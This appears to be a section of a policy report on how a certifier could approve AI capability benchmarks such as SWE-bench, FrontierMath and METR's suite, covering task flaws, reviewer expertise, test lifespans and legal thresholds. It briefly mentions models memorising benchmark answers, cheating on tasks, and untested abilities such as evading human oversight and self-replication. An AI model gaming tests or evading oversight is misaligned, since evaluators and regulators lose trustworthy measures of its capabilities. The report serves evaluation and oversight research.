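Epoch found the errors in its own benchmark, METR recognised the limits of its own suite, and OpenAI withdrew its support for two benchmarks that it had used. These cases suggest that people who build and run tests are the best judges of them, but outsiders were earlier in both coding cases, which weakens that conclusion. Wang and colleagues published 11 months before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, and the LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro came five months before OpenAI's.

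In both cases the delay came mostly after someone had published the evidence. No one had a duty to answer it, and the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro could ignore the commenter who wrote to them. OpenAI's announcements mattered because other developers pay attention to OpenAI in a way they don't to an academic with the same findings. A certifier required to respond to credible complaints within 60 days would have had to examine SWE-bench Verified in the spring of 2025.

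Outsiders could audit the coding benchmarks because the tasks were public, but publication also let models learn the answers. Epoch kept most of FrontierMath private, which protected it from memorisation but left outsiders unable to check the answers. A certifier could avoid this trade-off by examining private tasks in confidence.

Developers can also gain by abandoning a benchmark on which their rivals do better or their own progress looks slow. The evidence on whether this motivated OpenAI is mixed. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified began with problems that its own model had failed, but OpenAI also published evidence that its models had memorised answers, and later admitted that it had recommended a bad replacement.

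A developer that advertises its model's coding ability wants high scores, so it has reason to look for tests that wrongly reject the model's work. If a law required safeguards above a certain level of hacking skill, the same developer would benefit from such faulty tests. The engineers who found 82 unfair problems in SWE-bench Verified were working for a company that wanted to know why its models were failing. We shouldn't expect developers to search as hard for flaws that keep their models below a legal threshold. A certifier would have to look for those flaws itself, especially since the academics who studied SWE-bench mostly looked for inflated scores.

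Academics have also examined benchmarks across the field. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers assess 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles included evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The team used its findings to write a checklist for benchmark authors, which includes defining what they are measuring, sampling tasks representatively and checking any automatic grading.

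This is good evidence that outsiders can judge the design of a test from documents. A certifier could reject a method with no uncertainty estimate on the day it arrived. But a reviewer reading the article about a benchmark would probably not notice a wrong answer to one of its problems. Expert reviewers also disagree. When two of them coded the same 46 articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a regulator couldn't safely base a decision on one reviewer's completed checklist.

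Caban cites a preprint that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Anyone who ran such an agent, whether at a developer, a university or a regulator, would have found that problem in an afternoon.

### The people who can do this work

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that reviewers of a method need deep expertise in both evaluation and the risk under test, for example to tell whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only general microbiology. The forum, whose members are AI companies, says few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. It adds that a review of the methodology can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test, so a certifier also needs people who can run it.

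People with this combination of skills work for the developers, a few specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, government institutes and universities. Thurnherr and colleagues say much of the expertise and data for developing evaluations is in the private sector, though they think a public body with enough money could build up its own over time. Bean and colleagues came mostly from universities, but their affiliations included AISI.

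The specialists have little time to reconsider their methods. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get a few days with a model before release, but that even then they often share one connection with a usage cap, which prevents large evaluations. Nobody could design and validate a new method in that time, so a certifier would have to approve methods before the models arrive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing to start during training, because a badly behaved model can cause harm before release. Methods would then need approval even earlier.

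Fathom, which campaigns for private verifiers, acknowledges in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that evaluators often build the tests they administer. One evaluator describes a car company worried that its AI system would distract drivers. No benchmark existed for that risk, so the evaluators had to write one. Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, says there is no settled way to test AI agents because they can encounter so many situations. Licensed verifiers would often face the same lack of established tests, and a second firm might never have seen the test behind a verdict.

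Experienced software engineers, who are easier to find than measurement specialists, can do some of the work. OpenAI used them to audit SWE-bench Pro, after training them in the benchmark's goals and the common types of flaw. The audit involved at least 1,430 reviews, five for each of 286 flagged tasks. If each review took an hour, 18 engineers could finish in about two weeks. A certifier might therefore manage with a small permanent staff of measurement specialists and a budget for hiring software engineers or mathematicians by the week.

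This is harder for dangerous capabilities. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. One vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million and lose its value once developers fixed the flaws. UK AISI lists what to prioritise as an open question for government evaluators, because they have limited money, people and time.

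AI models can take over part of the checking. OpenAI says they now make it practical to inspect prompts, tests and records in a depth that used to cost too much, and Epoch's review found errors that earlier human reviews had missed. But AI models also miss some kinds of fault. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, human reviewers chose inadequate tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the process led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. A certifier that used AI models would be relying on products of the companies it judges, so it should at least use models from several developers and measure how many known errors each one catches.

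### How long tests last and how long certifiers take

FrontierMath's Tier 4 shows how quickly models can saturate even a very hard test. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when the tier was new in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. By then, the corrected version of the test had been in use for only about three months.

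The table compares how long tests last with how long the candidate certifiers take to do their work. The comparison is rough because the figures measure different things.

| Test or candidate | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Tests* | | |
| AISI's Cooling Tower | From a failed attempt by Mythos Preview to the first completion | 1 month |
| METR's current suite | From introduction to a result METR called not robust | 5 months |
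| SWE-bench Pro | Rise in the best score from 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | From about 5% to saturation | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | From release until OpenAI stopped using it | 18 months |
| *Candidates* | | |
| Safety institute | Testing one model; no record of approving methods | Days to several weeks |
| Scientific panel | PCAST's second look at forensic methods, with criteria already agreed | Under 4 months |
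| Regulator (Ofcom) | Estimate for one detection tool, after 6 to 14 months of preparation | 4 to 9 months |
| Accreditor | Interval between checks on a laboratory | 1 to 2 years |
| Licensing office (California) | From the law's enactment to the deadline for criteria | About 15 months |
| Standards body | Usual time at ISO; European average | 3 years; 6 years |
| Regulator (FDA) | Typical time before an applicant can submit full evidence on a biomarker | Over 4 years |
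| Court | *Daubert*, from first to last ruling | 6 years |

A method that stays useful for 14 months and takes four to approve would serve a regulator for 10 months. Under the usual ISO procedure, Tier 4 would have been saturated almost two years before the standard appeared. On these figures, only an institute, a panel or a well-prepared regulator could certify specific sets of tasks while they were still useful. The institute's figure is the least certain of the three, because testing a model with an existing method is easier than establishing that the method is valid.

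A saturated test can still be useful. If a law imposes safeguards on every model that can take over a small company network, a test that all new models pass still classifies each of them correctly. Finding out quickly that a test is unfit matters most before the first model crosses the legal threshold, and again if the legislature wants a higher threshold that the old test can't measure. Faulty grading is worse than saturation because it can misclassify models at any threshold.

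A certifier can and should withdraw approval of a test faster than it grants it. Epoch published a warning about FrontierMath on 11 May 2026 and a corrected set 32 days later. It could act that quickly because nobody's legal duties depended on the test. A certifier would have to hear from the affected developers, but it could publish a warning at once and suspend the test's most serious uses while it investigated.

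### Approving a test for a limited time

A certifier could provisionally approve a test on partial evidence and limit the consequences of its results. For example, the ten-run hacking protocol is too imprecise to establish whether a model completes an attack at least half the time, but regulators could still use it to choose which models need a longer test. Suppose a developer had to pay for about 50 runs if its model completed the attack in at least three of the ten. A model with a true completion rate of 50% would reach that threshold about 95% of the time, compared with about 7% for a model with a true rate of 10%. The developer of a harmless model would occasionally pay for extra tests but would not face required safeguards or a fine on weak evidence.

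Provisional approvals tend to last. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran a further trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw the approval until 2023. An AI certifier should therefore require the validation study to be under way before provisional approval begins, and let the approval end automatically if the results are late.

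Ordinary approvals need an end date too. One year would be a reasonable maximum, but three of the five tests in the table changed substantially in less time. Approval should end early if a model can recite the tasks, if an audit finds too many faulty tasks, or if the way cheating is handled determines whether a model falls above or below the threshold.

After a method expires, the law should also keep existing duties in force and presume that a developer's next model exceeds the threshold too, until an approved method shows otherwise. If the duties ended with the method, developers would gain from every delay in replacing it, as some companies did when Europe's standards were late. Under the presumption, developers would want a replacement quickly. They might also press the certifier to accept an easy test, so the replacement should meet the same published requirements as the original.

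### Approving the way testers check tasks

The certifier could instead approve a procedure for making and checking tasks, and let testers use any set of tasks that passes. The failures described above suggest what the procedure should include. An agent that does nothing must fail, as must plausible wrong answers like those Yu and colleagues wrote, and correct answers reached by an unusual route must pass. Testers must also read the records of successful runs for signs of cheating and check whether models remember the tasks. They could then take only weeks to replace tasks that no longer work, without applying again.

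The procedure would also have to test the reviewers. If 42% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty, a random sample of ten would have contained at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time. Yet Epoch estimated the rate at about 5% from its early second reviews. If both reviews counted the same sort of error, the early reviewers caught roughly one in eight faulty problems, and a larger sample would not have helped much. The certifier could plant known errors among the tasks and count how many the reviewers find, to help estimate how many real errors remain.

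Mathematics allows stricter checking than network simulation, because proof-checking software can verify a solution but can't establish that a simulated network resembles a real one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 problems whose solutions a program called Lean can verify step by step, which removes the risk of a wrong answer key. The problem statements can still be wrong. People had already translated 50 of them into Lean's language in a project run by Google. Epoch directed an AI model to translate the other 18 and warns that those may contain errors.

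Someone would still have to decide whether each new set of tasks satisfied the procedure. If testers decided this themselves, the certifier would have to inspect a random sample of their task sets and have the power to cancel results based on any that did not satisfy the procedure.

### When no method is good enough

Any certifier, not just a scientific panel, should be free to say that no adequate method exists. METR came close to saying this about GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not accept any of its three estimates as a robust measurement, and used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A certifier under pressure to produce a number might have chosen 11.3 hours because the usual rule gave that result.

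Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These are among the abilities that matter most if the concern is people losing control of an AI system. Some evaluators have private tests for them, but a certifier would have to examine each test from scratch.

The consequences of that answer would affect how honestly people gave it. If "no adequate method" meant no duty, developers would have a reason to want tests rejected. If it meant the strictest duties for everyone, a few officials could impose enormous costs by finding fault with a test, and companies would lobby them to accept it. The legislature could instead fall back on a criterion that needs no capability test. The EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than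 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and lets the developer argue otherwise. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can check it without waiting for agreement on a test.
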